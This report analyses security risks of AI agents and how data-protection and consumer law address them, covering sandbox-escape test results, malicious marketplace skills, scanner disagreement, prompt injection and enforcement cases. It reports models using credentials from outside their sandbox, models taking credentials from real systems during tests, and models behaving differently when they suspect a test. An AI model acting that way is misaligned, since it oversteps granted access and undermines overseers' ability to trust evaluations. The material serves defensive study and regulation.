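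*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5. Only a limited group of organisations has access to Mythos, but the result also matters for Fable, which anyone can use. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

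Later in the month, *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reported lower rates across more than 1,700 scenarios, with 0.6% to 1.6% for the latest Claude models and 25.8% for Mythos 5. The two sets of results may be based on different scenarios or definitions of misuse. In both, the rate fell by a factor of 12 or more.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehaved far less often than earlier models had. For an operator, this means the sandbox failed to contain the agent much more often than the 3.1% suggests, and what happened next depended on how the model behaved.

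The researchers built the scenarios to be tempting, so none of these percentages is a forecast for ordinary office work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one task in a thousand left a usable key within the agent's reach. Over a million tasks, a 39% misuse rate would produce 390 misuses and a 3.1% rate would produce 31. Operators can reduce the share of tasks that expose a key by keeping keys away from the agent.

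Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites audits from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2. Reviewers who examined the model's internal workings judged that in 43% of the transcripts it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. These audits were separate from the sandbox tests, so the 43% cannot be used to correct the 3.1%, but it is a good reason not to assume that the rate is equally low outside the laboratory.

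Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case, code written by Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, where the code took credentials and reached more of the company's infrastructure.

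Unlike an assistant taking a shortcut in office work, the models in these incidents were carrying out simulated attacks, and they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models. As in the sandbox tests, though, there was a faulty boundary with something useful on the other side. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This is some evidence that such events were rare, but Anthropic ran the search itself, relied partly on Claude to review the results, and had missed the fourth case in an earlier, smaller search.

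Operators can reduce the problem without waiting for better models. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested three measures: telling the model where the sandbox ends and what the rules are, checking its actions before they run, and giving it a way to report holes it finds. Simple measures of this kind reduced the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. With the full reduction, a model that had reached outside in a third of cases would still do so in just over 1% of them.

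McDaniel argues that written instructions only guide an agent, and that operators should rely on sandboxes and fixed checks that the agent cannot override by arguing. The Anthropic results support using both instructions and sandboxes, since instructions evidently help and a sandbox may have an unnoticed hole. Removing unneeded keys works even when both fail. If the dental practice stores only a calendar key on the assistant's computer, neither a thief nor the assistant can find a key to the mail in that computer's files.

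## Unsafe plugins and hidden instructions

An owner who has closed an agent's gateway and limited its keys can still let an attacker in by installing a plugin. The plugin may be malicious, or an honest developer may have carelessly given it far more access than it needs. Even a sound plugin may fetch an email or web page in which a stranger has hidden instructions for the agent. Checking publishers might keep out malicious plugins, but it would not stop these hidden instructions.

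### How a plugin reaches an agent

Most of the research concerns skills, the kind of plugin that OpenClaw and several programming agents use. A skill is a text file of instructions in ordinary language, sometimes with scripts attached. Its author publishes it in an online marketplace, and a user installs it. The agent loads the skill's full text into the model's input whenever the skill's description seems useful for a task (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026).

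A skill needs no credential of its own because it uses the agent's. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a skill has the agent's full authority, so it can use the agent's files and logged-in accounts. If the dental practice adds a skill that puts the weather in the calendar, that skill can also access the mail. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what people approve and what skills do. A user approves a skill once, and it can then read files, download code and open network connections without further approval.

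Marketplaces differ in how much they control. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, stores the skills itself and requires publishers to log in with an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Skills.sh is an index that links to other people's GitHub pages and has no publisher login. It listed over 1.3 million skills in October 2026, according to *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

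An index of this kind can point to the wrong person's code. If a developer abandons an account name, someone else can sometimes register it and publish a different skill at the old address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on two marketplaces that pointed to seven GitHub projects vulnerable to this takeover. One of those skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers registered the names themselves to keep them away from attackers.

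A plugin can also change after a user has approved it. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied tool servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The standard requires a server to describe its tools when a user installs it, but lets it change those descriptions later. Two common installation commands fetch a fresh copy each time the server starts, so the user may be running a version they never looked at.

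### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The best-known audit of ClawHub is *ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi. Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and judged 341 (12%) to be malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign. Those skills were disguised as useful tools, such as video summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers, and their professional-looking instructions told the user to first install another program, hosted elsewhere on the internet, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February 2026, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, and their share had fallen below 8%.

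Other audits of the young marketplace found very different shares of malicious skills. *ClawdPwned* examined 2,556 skills and found 49 that were likely malicious, or about 2%, while Unit 42 cites a figure of roughly 17% from the security company Bitdefender. The difference probably depends largely on whether each audit caught the big campaign and how it counted near-identical copies. *MalSkillBench* (2026) assembled 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, found that 86.3% of them used the same fake-prerequisite trick, and concluded that such collections reflect a few large campaigns. The percentages therefore reflect the activity of a few publishers more than the honesty of skill developers in general. Koi also counted listings whether or not anyone had installed them, so its figure doesn't measure how many users were harmed.

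### How many skills are unsafe

To measure how common weaknesses of any kind were, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 that remained after filtering. Automated rules and language-model filters flagged suspicious skills, and another language model then judged each of these in context. The researchers found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the analysed skills and a high-severity one in 5.2%.

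"Vulnerability" here covers deliberate theft, careless code and anything that could enable harm, because the method could not reliably tell these apart. A skill that only installs the newest version of another program counts, since an attacker might one day tamper with that program. The researchers write that the high-severity patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but they assigned severity by type of pattern and had no evidence about individual skill authors.

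Two people labelled a sample of 200 skills by hand. On that sample, 86.7% of the method's alarms were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Repeated runs gave somewhat different results, so the study reports a range of 23% to 30% around its 26.1% estimate. It also excluded 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those collected, because the pages holding them had disappeared. Marketplaces and users are more likely to remove a malicious skill than a harmless one, so this survivorship bias could make the 5.2% estimate too low.

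In a follow-up study, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, an overlapping team (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what skills do when they run. The team collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026 and searched them for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake credentials and recorded whether it sent the credentials anywhere or did anything else its description did not mention. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection. A single actor who imitated known brands had published 54.1% of the malicious skills.

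The high-severity share in the earlier study is more than 30 times the confirmed share in the later one, so most high-severity skills were probably not malicious. But 0.16% is a minimum, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and an attack could start later. When the researchers re-examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates would include about 80 attacks, which would raise the total share to roughly 0.24%. However, 93.2% of the re-examined skills contained triggers that never fired during the test, and it is unclear what those would have done.

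Even 0.16% is a poor guide to the risk on ClawHub, where a campaign had raised the share to 12% within weeks. A user's risk depends on which marketplace they use, when they use it and what they search for.

### Whether users can tell

Regulators may not be able to rely on informed users to avoid malicious tool servers. Song and colleagues tested this with 20 people, mostly researchers, students and developers, 18 of whom already knew something about the protocol. Each person picked servers for a travel-planning agent from a mock marketplace of 13, four of them malicious. Fifteen of the 20 chose at least one malicious server. Participants picked about three servers each, and a random choice of three would include a malicious one 71% of the time. Their judgement therefore seems to have given them no protection, though the sample was small and some servers suited the task better than others.

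The researchers then told the participants that four of the servers were malicious and asked them to identify which ones. One participant, a developer with a security background, found all four, and eight found none. That developer admitted to checking an agent's permission requests only the first couple of times and then approving everything by default. Nine participants said they had stopped examining such warnings closely.

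A marketplace's safety label does not guarantee that anyone has reviewed a plugin carefully. Song and colleagues submitted a test server to three marketplaces. Its code contained a disguised function, and its documentation stated plainly that the server simulated malicious behaviour. All three marketplaces accepted it, and one labelled it "safe to use". The label was true in a sense, since the disguised function did nothing harmful, but anyone who had read the documentation would have asked questions first.

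Popularity is also weak evidence that a skill is safe. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 19.3% of the skills on Skills.sh were flagged by at least one scanner, as were 16.2% of those with more than 1,000 installations. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of the most popular skills on ClawHub failed its audit. An audit that fails so many popular skills may be too strict, but neither result supports trusting a skill because many people have installed it.

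### Three scanners, one marketplace

That leaves automated scanning, which marketplaces already do. ClawHub runs three scanners on each skill, and Koc and colleagues compared the results for 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May 2026:

- VirusTotal passes the files to about 70 antivirus engines and also checks the reputation of web addresses. It is good at recognising known malware.
- Static analysis searches the text and code for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files, without running anything.
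- SkillSpector, made by the chip company NVIDIA, uses rules and a language model to assess what a skill tells the agent to do, how much access it wants and whether it discloses this.

ClawHub then uses a language model to classify the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the three results and other information, such as where the skill came from.

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
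|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |
| All | 67,453 | 7.7% | 6.6% | 48.7% | 47.2% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the marketplace, but 81.9% of those skills had a flag from only one scanner. All three flagged just 468. For any two scanners, the skills both flagged made up at most 10.4% of those either flagged. On a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, no pair scored above 0.082.

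Much of this happens because the scanners examine different things. SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones, while VirusTotal did almost the reverse. A skill that openly copies meeting notes to local files got SkillSpector's highest risk score, 100, but still got a clean verdict because it does what is described. A controller for Roku television devices came from a known OpenClaw maintainer but got a suspicious verdict because it could also take commands through channels barely mentioned in its description. Another skill got a malicious verdict for helping users bypass websites' bot defences, although it may not endanger whoever installs it.

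Koc and colleagues work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, so they were partly studying their own products. They also stress that ClawHub's verdicts are automated. People have independently confirmed that some skills are malicious, but the published data do not include those labels. The high VirusTotal figure for malicious skills is partly circular, because the model that gives the verdict is first given the VirusTotal result. The disagreement between the scanners does not depend on the verdicts, though, and Holzbauer and colleagues also found disagreement when they compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, and all five flagged 33.

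Gao and colleagues compared four scanners' reports on 386 skills and found that 79.9% of the risks appeared in only one scanner's report. Some of the disagreement is only about labels. In a separate set of malicious skills, two scanners flagged the same command, but one classified it as tampering with other software and the other as running code from a remote source. In other cases, the scanners differed on whether to block a skill. One scanner blocked a voice-message skill that handled an access token carelessly, another passed it with a medium rating for a different reason, and the other two passed it without mentioning the token.

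Many flags are probably false alarms. In 2,887 cases that two scanners both flagged, Holzbauer and colleagues compared the skill with the software project around it. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. However, they had to leave out ClawHub, where Koi found its campaign, and a careful attacker could write a convincing project around a malicious skill.

Results also change over time. In the Holzbauer study, from around March 2026, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills for which it had a result. By the end of May the figure was 8.0%. ClawHub had roughly quadrupled by then, and the scanner or its settings may have changed too.

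A legal duty to "scan plugins" therefore has no settled meaning. ClawHub could meet it with static analysis, which flags one skill in 15, or with SkillSpector, which flags about half. If the law also required ClawHub to block every skill flagged by at least one scanner, it would have to block 15,273 skills that it considers clean, and it still would not block 50 of the 206 malicious ones. If the law required blocking only when all three scanners agreed, ClawHub would block at most 14 of the 206, because SkillSpector flagged no more than 14 of them.

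Koc and colleagues conclude that a marketplace should combine several kinds of evidence and show users the evidence behind each verdict. That is sensible for a marketplace, but a court could not use it to decide which warning should have led to a skill's removal. A regulator could require something narrower, such as checking every plugin for known malware, and accept that this would miss most of the carelessly written ones.

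### Why hidden instructions have no full fix

Even a scanner that classified every plugin correctly would miss a prompt injection in an email that arrives next week. People usually compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use the SQL language to send commands to their databases. On a badly built site, a visitor could type part of a database command into a form and the database would carry it out. Developers can prevent this completely by having the site send its command separately from the visitor's text, so that the database never treats that text as a command.

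*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix does not work for prompt injection. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, without treating instructions and data differently. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, mark outside text as data or try to detect attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but a filter for known phrases is weak protection because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection. Rescorla is slightly more cautious, writing that a robust defence may be infeasible with current model designs, which leaves open the possibility that a different design could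 allow one.

Song and colleagues measured how often such attacks worked on five leading models of early 2025. When they placed hostile instructions in an outside source that a tool consulted, the attack succeeded in 81% of attempts. Those models are now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. Across all the attacks, Llama 3.1 had the lowest success rate, mostly because it was bad at using tools and seldom because it recognised an attack. With only five models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that agents do not necessarily become safer as they become more capable.

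Because attacks will sometimes succeed, current practice tries to limit the damage they can do. David C recommends controls outside the model, which work the same way whatever the model has read, and relays the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more rights than that person. Under that rule, the dental practice's assistant could suggest an appointment when it reads a stranger's email, but could not forward other patients' mail.

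Willison (2026) endorses monitoring unattended agents and restricting their network access, in addition to sandboxing them and keeping keys out of their reach. Automatic approval systems are a weaker defence. Willison describes a case in which a safety classifier let an agent start a malicious program and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it.

Hidden instructions can distort an agent's judgement even when its actions are limited. Rescorla points out that such limits can prevent harmful side effects but cannot stop a hidden instruction from making a model give a paper a good review. Similarly, an assistant with no power to send or delete anything could still tell the dentist that a fraudulent invoice is genuine. If the dentist pays it, the attack has succeeded even though the assistant broke no access rules.

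One argument for regulating security failures first is that their remedies already exist, and prompt injection is the hardest case for that argument. A regulator can require an operator to put a password on a gateway and then check that it is there. No comparable control ends prompt injection, so a rule can only require limits on the damage, and someone has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable for a given use. David C says that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model. The history of SQL injection is also discouraging. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, and safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches.

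### What a rule could require

Removing known malware is the easiest duty to define. When Liu, Chen and colleagues reported the 157 malicious skills they had found, the marketplaces removed all of them. But marketplaces remove a skill only after it has been published, and removal doesn't delete installed copies or cancel stolen passwords. The ClawHub campaign consisted of hundreds of nearly identical skills under different names, so a publisher who loses one listing can easily post another.

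A duty to verify publishers' identity would make that harder. One actor was behind more than half of the 157 confirmed skills, and another campaign was behind nearly all of those Koi first found, so banning a few people could have a large effect. A GitHub login verifies little, because someone can open a new account under an invented name. Stronger checks would deter some hobbyists who publish useful skills for free. A publisher with a known name can also still do careless work, as the Roku controller shows.

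A digital signature lets an agent check that a plugin is exactly what its publisher released. If agents refused unsigned or altered plugins, a stranger who took over an abandoned GitHub name could not pass off a new skill as the old one. When Koc and colleagues described ClawHub's publication process, signing was only a proposal. A dishonest publisher could still sign a malicious update, and signing does not cover a program that the skill tells the user to download from somewhere else. Most of the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* collected from ClawHub relied on such downloads.

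Declared permissions would help against careless plugins as well as malicious ones. The weather skill would have to state that it needs the calendar and a weather site, and the agent's software would refuse it anything else. This enforcement is essential because a declaration may be false. Guo and colleagues cite a study of 10,240 tool servers, about 13% of which contained undocumented high-risk functions. *ClawdPwned* also proposes asking the user to confirm individual actions, but some participants had stopped reading warnings, which suggests that this works only if the questions are rare.

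Setting permissions for each plugin still leaves risks from combining plugins. Guo and colleagues warn that two skills can be harmless alone and dangerous together, for instance if one reads private files and the other posts messages online. Even when permissions are enforced, an agent allowed to read email can also read emails that contain hidden instructions, so the maker or operator would have to restrict what the agent can do after reading them.

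## Rules for organisations that run AI systems

Hardly any of the law that covers these failures mentions AI. These laws apply to operators because they hold personal data, sell to consumers or run a bank. The legal duties take two forms. An *open standard of care* requires "appropriate" or "reasonable" measures but doesn't list them. An *itemised rule* names the required control, such as a second login factor.

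Suppose the dental practice leaves its assistant's gateway open to the internet with no password. A regulator applying an open standard has to argue that a competent practice would have closed it. With an itemised rule, the regulator only has to find the relevant line and check that the rule covers dental practices, but these rules usually don't cover them.

### The GDPR's open standard

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's data-protection law, and the UK kept a very similar version after leaving the EU. The GDPR places duties on "controllers", who decide why and how to use personal data, and on "processors", who handle data on a controller's behalf. The dental practice is a controller, and a software company that hosts the assistant and stores patients' mail for the practice is a processor.

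Article 32 requires both to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to achieve a level of security that suits the risk. Which measures are appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the data use, and the risk to people (GDPR.eu, *Art. 32 GDPR Security of processing*). The article gives a few general examples, such as encryption and regular testing, but none of them mentions passwords, gateways or API keys.

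Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start. By default, they must also keep personal data from being open to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned chooses otherwise. An open gateway comes close to what this rule forbids. The trade news site PPC Land argues that OpenClaw does not, on its face, meet the standard, because users can install any plugin and give the agent full access to their systems. But Article 25 applies only to controllers, and a project that only publishes code is not normally the controller of its users' mail. The practice that installs the software is therefore responsible for the defaults it accepts, even though the project chose them.

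Article 33 of the GDPR gives a controller 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, as Willkie's *Security of Personal Data Under GDPR* explains. The Dutch authority already receives such reports about AI tools. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes two, one about a medical practice employee who typed patients' data into a chatbot and one about a telecoms employee who entered a file of customer addresses. Nobody had broken in in either case, so the duty to report also covers breaches that don't involve an attack.

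The duty to report breaches does not cover every security failure. An open gateway generally becomes a reportable breach only when someone accesses the data behind it, so an operator who finds a gateway open but sees no sign of access may have nothing to report.

### What "appropriate" meant for Advanced and Capita

Advanced Computer Software supplies IT to the National Health Service and other care providers. In August 2022, an attacker logged in to one of Advanced's health and care systems using the valid username and password of a customer account that had no second login factor. About five and a half hours later, the attacker probably used a known software flaw, Zerologon, to become a network administrator. These details come from the *Penalty Notice* (2025) issued by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator.

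The attacker took data on 79,404 people, including details of how to get into the homes of 890 people receiving care. Advanced took systems offline to contain the attack, and 658 customers lost access to software, some for more than nine months.

Because Article 32 does not mention second login factors, the ICO had to show why Advanced needed one:

- **State of the art.** Citrix, which made the remote-access software the attacker came through, had recommended a second factor in 2016. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre did the same in 2018, and Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme, required one wherever it was available.
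- **Cost.** Advanced had built and tested a working system in spring 2021. It held back from a full rollout because it expected customers to resist and planned to replace the older products anyway.
- **Risk.** The systems held medical records of vulnerable people.

Advanced objected that some of its customers' staff, such as part-time cleaners, had no work device to use as a second authentication factor. The ICO recorded the objection but still found a breach of Article 32.

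The ICO dealt with Zerologon in the same way. Microsoft had released a fix in August 2020, two years before the attack, and Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme, required organisations to install critical updates within 14 days. Advanced could not show that it had installed the fix on the affected server. The GDPR does not contain this 14-day limit, but the ICO used it as evidence of what "appropriate" means.

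Partial coverage also failed to protect Advanced. The two applications that held about 95% of the personal data in its health and care systems already had two-factor authentication, but the attacker got in through the systems that held the other 5% and reached the whole environment. An organisation that protects its main systems but forgets one experimental agent could be similarly exposed.

The ICO first proposed a fine of £6.09 million and settled for £3,076,320, according to its *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025). The final sum includes a 20% discount for settling, without which the fine would have been about £3.85 million. Clifford Chance's *ICO fines processor after inadequate security measures lead to widespread disruption* (2025) notes that this was the ICO's first fine on a processor under the UK GDPR. Companies that host AI assistants for others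 therefore cannot assume that only their customers will be held responsible for a breach.

The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) describes a case that was more about excessive access. In March 2023, an employee of Capita, an outsourcing company, unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Capita had not separated its administrator accounts into tiers, so the attacker could gain administrator rights and move between parts of the network. Someone had flagged this weakness at least three times. The attacker stole information about 6.6 million people.

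When it fined Capita, the ICO again used outside guidance to define the state of the art. Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO Issues a £14 Million Fine for Poor Data Security* lists the National Cyber Security Centre, Microsoft and the international standard ISO 27001 among the sources. According to HSF Kramer's *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breaches*, the ICO said that Capita should have had tiered accounts and managed privileged access in line with least privilege. An operator whose AI agent has all of its creator's access would therefore struggle to argue that least privilege is too new to count as an appropriate measure.

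The ICO proposed a fine of £45 million but settled for £14 million, of which Capita plc pays £8 million and Capita Pension Solutions £6 million. Both companies agreed not to appeal, as Advanced had, so no tribunal has tested the ICO's reasoning in the Capita or Advanced case. Other operators can therefore learn more from the decisions about how the ICO reasons than about what a judge would accept.

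### "Reasonable" security in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on data security, as DFRLab's *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024) points out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, fills part of the gap by enforcing Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. A company deceives customers if it promises security that it does not provide. Poor security can also be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. DFRLab counted 47 such cybersecurity cases, and companies have to work out from such cases what security the FTC considers "reasonable".

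One of the more detailed recent cases concerns GoDaddy, which hosts websites for about five million customers. The FTC's *Complaint* lists eight security practices that GoDaddy lacked. The company did not have a full list of its own machines, and in September 2020 it could see about 15,000 of the roughly 450,000 devices it eventually identified.

Another alleged failure closely resembles those at AI services. GoDaddy had built an internet-facing interface that let its support staff retrieve customers' login credentials and private encryption keys. The interface did not require a second login factor or use certificates to check which programs were connecting to it. Between 2019 and December 2022, intruders repeatedly got into customers' websites and data. GoDaddy had meanwhile advertised "award-winning security", so the FTC could use the same lapses to argue both deception and unfairness.

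The settlement became final on 21 May 2025, according to National Law Review's *FTC Order with GoDaddy Finalized Over Lax Data Security* (2025). It turns the open standard into an itemised rule for one company. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires, among other things:

- a second login factor for staff that resists phishing and does not rely on phone calls or text messages;
- encrypted connections to interfaces of the kind described above, with limits on how many requests a caller can make and monitoring for attacks;
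- a scan of the company's networks for vulnerabilities at least once a day;
- an independent assessment after the first year and then every two years, for 20 years.

GoDaddy may use a different login method if its head of security approves it in writing as equally secure. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the FTC mentions no payment in its summary of the order. The order does not bind other hosting companies, but it strongly suggests what the FTC expects.

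The FTC has applied the same standard to stolen credentials. In December 2025 it approved a proposed settlement with Illuminate Education, a supplier of school software. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Settles with Illuminate for Data Breach of 10M Students* (2025), a hacker used a former employee's credentials to reach data on more than 10 million students. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that the FTC faulted Illuminate for failing to audit and remove inactive accounts. Leaving an OAuth grant active after an employee stops using an AI tool is a similar lapse, although the FTC has not said so in this case.

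### Rules that name the control

New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms, 23 NYCRR Part 500, is much more direct. Since 1 November 2025, section 500.12 has required multi-factor authentication (a second login factor) for "any individual accessing any information systems" of a covered firm (Justia, *Section 500.12*). Under this wording, the gap at Advanced would have been a violation regardless of what Citrix recommended in 2016. Firms must also certify their compliance every year. The 2026 deadline was 15 April (Data Protection Report, *NY DFS's New MFA Guidance*, 2026).

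The rule is short, but it needed a lot of explanation. The Department of Financial Services published six new answers to frequently asked questions about it on 10 December 2025 and revised them by late February 2026. Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Releases and Revises Comprehensive Multi-Factor Authentication FAQs* (2026) describes the level of detail as unusual for the department.

The word "individual" also creates a problem for AI agents. Suppose a New York insurer gives its mail assistant an OAuth token, and every employee logs in with a second factor, as section 500.12 requires. A thief then copies the assistant's token, as happened to Drift's customers, and reads the mail without logging in. The insurer may have fully complied with section 500.12. It still has duties that bear on the token, because other parts of the regulation, listed in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, cover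 access privileges, outside suppliers and risk assessment, but those parts are less clearly worded than section 500.12.

The EU has a longer list. Under NIS2, its directive on the security of networks and information systems in important sectors, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out detailed controls for certain digital businesses. The businesses covered include cloud providers, data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. AI companies are not a separate category, but one that sells a hosted assistant may count as a cloud provider.

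This regulation fits agents better than section 500.12 does, because its access rules cover software as well as people. A covered business must give each system its own identity and may let several people share an identity only where this is necessary and approved. This rule would apply to an agent that runs on a connection shared by a whole sales team. Access for outsiders, such as suppliers, must be limited in scope and duration.

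The table compares the two forms of law across the four main weaknesses. Numbers in the third column refer to the annex of the EU regulation.

| Weakness | Open standard | Itemised rule | How precisely the itemised rule names the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open service | GDPR Articles 25 and 32; FTC Act Section 5 | 6.7.2: forbid or switch off unneeded connections and services | Fairly precisely, but the operator decides which connections it needs |
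| Leaked credential | GDPR Article 32; Section 5, as with Illuminate | 11.6.2: change credentials at set intervals and whenever someone may have stolen them | Precisely on changing credentials, though the operator sets the interval; loosely on storing them |
| Excessive access | GDPR Article 32, as with Capita | 11.2.2: grant and withdraw access according to least privilege; also New York's section 500.7, on access privileges | It names the principle but cannot say what access a given task requires |
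| Unsafe plugin | GDPR Article 32; Section 5 if consumers suffer harm | 6.9.2: detect or prevent malicious or unauthorised software; 5.1.4: put security terms in suppliers' contracts | Loosely; the operator chooses the method of detection |

The rules cover plugins least well. A skill may be only a text file of instructions, and it is unclear whether that counts as "software". The contract terms apply to direct suppliers, but an anonymous publisher on ClawHub signs no contract with the people who install its skills. An operator could still comply by banning every plugin it has not approved. This is a stricter reading of "unauthorised", but an inspector can check it.

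The table has no row for prompt injection because neither form of law specifies a control for it. The EU regulation comes closest in its preamble, which suggests that businesses consider email and web filters to reduce exposure to malicious content, but such filters would miss many hidden instructions. A regulator applying Article 32 would more likely ask whether the operator had limited what the agent could do after reading a stranger's email.

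### Warnings about OpenClaw

OpenClaw spread so quickly that data-protection authorities issued warnings before anyone had decided a case. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued its warning on 12 February 2026. According to PPC Land, the authority told people and organisations not to use OpenClaw or similar agents on systems that hold sensitive data, such as access codes, financial records or identity documents. It told anyone who did so anyway to be careful with plugins, restrict access and replace any key that might have leaked. It also asked parents to check whether their children had installed such an agent at home.

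Most of this matches what security researchers had found. But the authority wrote that about a fifth of OpenClaw's plugins appeared to contain malware, and that figure deserves caution because it is higher than in any of the ClawHub audits described earlier.

The warning created no new duties. In it, the authority stated that the GDPR applies to open-source software just as it does to commercial products, so an organisation that loses customer data through OpenClaw cannot use the software's licence as a defence. The authority also asked for confirmation that the EU's AI Act covers such agents, which would make them subject to product-safety requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI* lists the stronger powers that GDPR regulators hold, including fines, unannounced inspections and orders to stop using data.

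After the Dutch warning, MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner* reported that the UK's commissioner considered agents a future concern. That is an odd description when thousands of OpenClaw gateways were already visible online, although nobody had shown that they were causing much harm. The two regulators disagree about priorities more than law. Article 32 has essentially the same wording in both countries, so a practice in Leeds with an open gateway has the same problem as one in Utrecht.

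Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a statement about the security and privacy risks of OpenClaw and similar tools. *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks*, a notice from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, relays the commissioner's concern that such agents may request extensive permissions on a user's system. Like the Dutch warning, this was advice to the people who install agents and could not change the software's default settings. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, applies directly to makers.

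### Who and what the rules miss

The largest gap is home use, as the Dutch advice to parents suggests. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so someone who runs OpenClaw at home to sort their own mail generally has no duty under Article 32. The New York and NIS2 rules do not cover them either. An authority can warn people who run open servers on home connections, but they usually have no legal duty that it could enforce.

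A second gap is harm that involves no personal data. If a stranger runs up a computing bill on a company's open Ollama server, Article 32 does not apply because no personal data has leaked. The EU regulation covers this case because it protects systems as well as data, but it applies only to the businesses on its list.

Section 5 can reach some of these harms. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders* describes the FTC's case against Illusory Systems, whose software moved digital assets between blockchains. The company released faulty code in June 2022, and hackers began exploiting it just over a month later. Consumers lost about $100 million, according to National Law Review, even after the company recovered some of the money. The FTC treated careless software development as an unfair practice even though consumers had lost assets and no leak of personal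 data was at issue. The same argument could work against a company whose badly secured agent let thieves spend its customers' money, but it would not work where a company's own open server ran up a bill that only the company had to pay.

The third gap is oversight of small operators. The dental practice has to comply with Article 32, but it files no yearly certificate, and a regulator has little reason to look at it until something goes wrong. Every enforcement case described above followed an intrusion. The UK GDPR did not require Advanced, as a processor, to notify the ICO. The ICO contacted the company after news reports that NHS services were down, but an open gateway at a four-person practice is unlikely to make the news.

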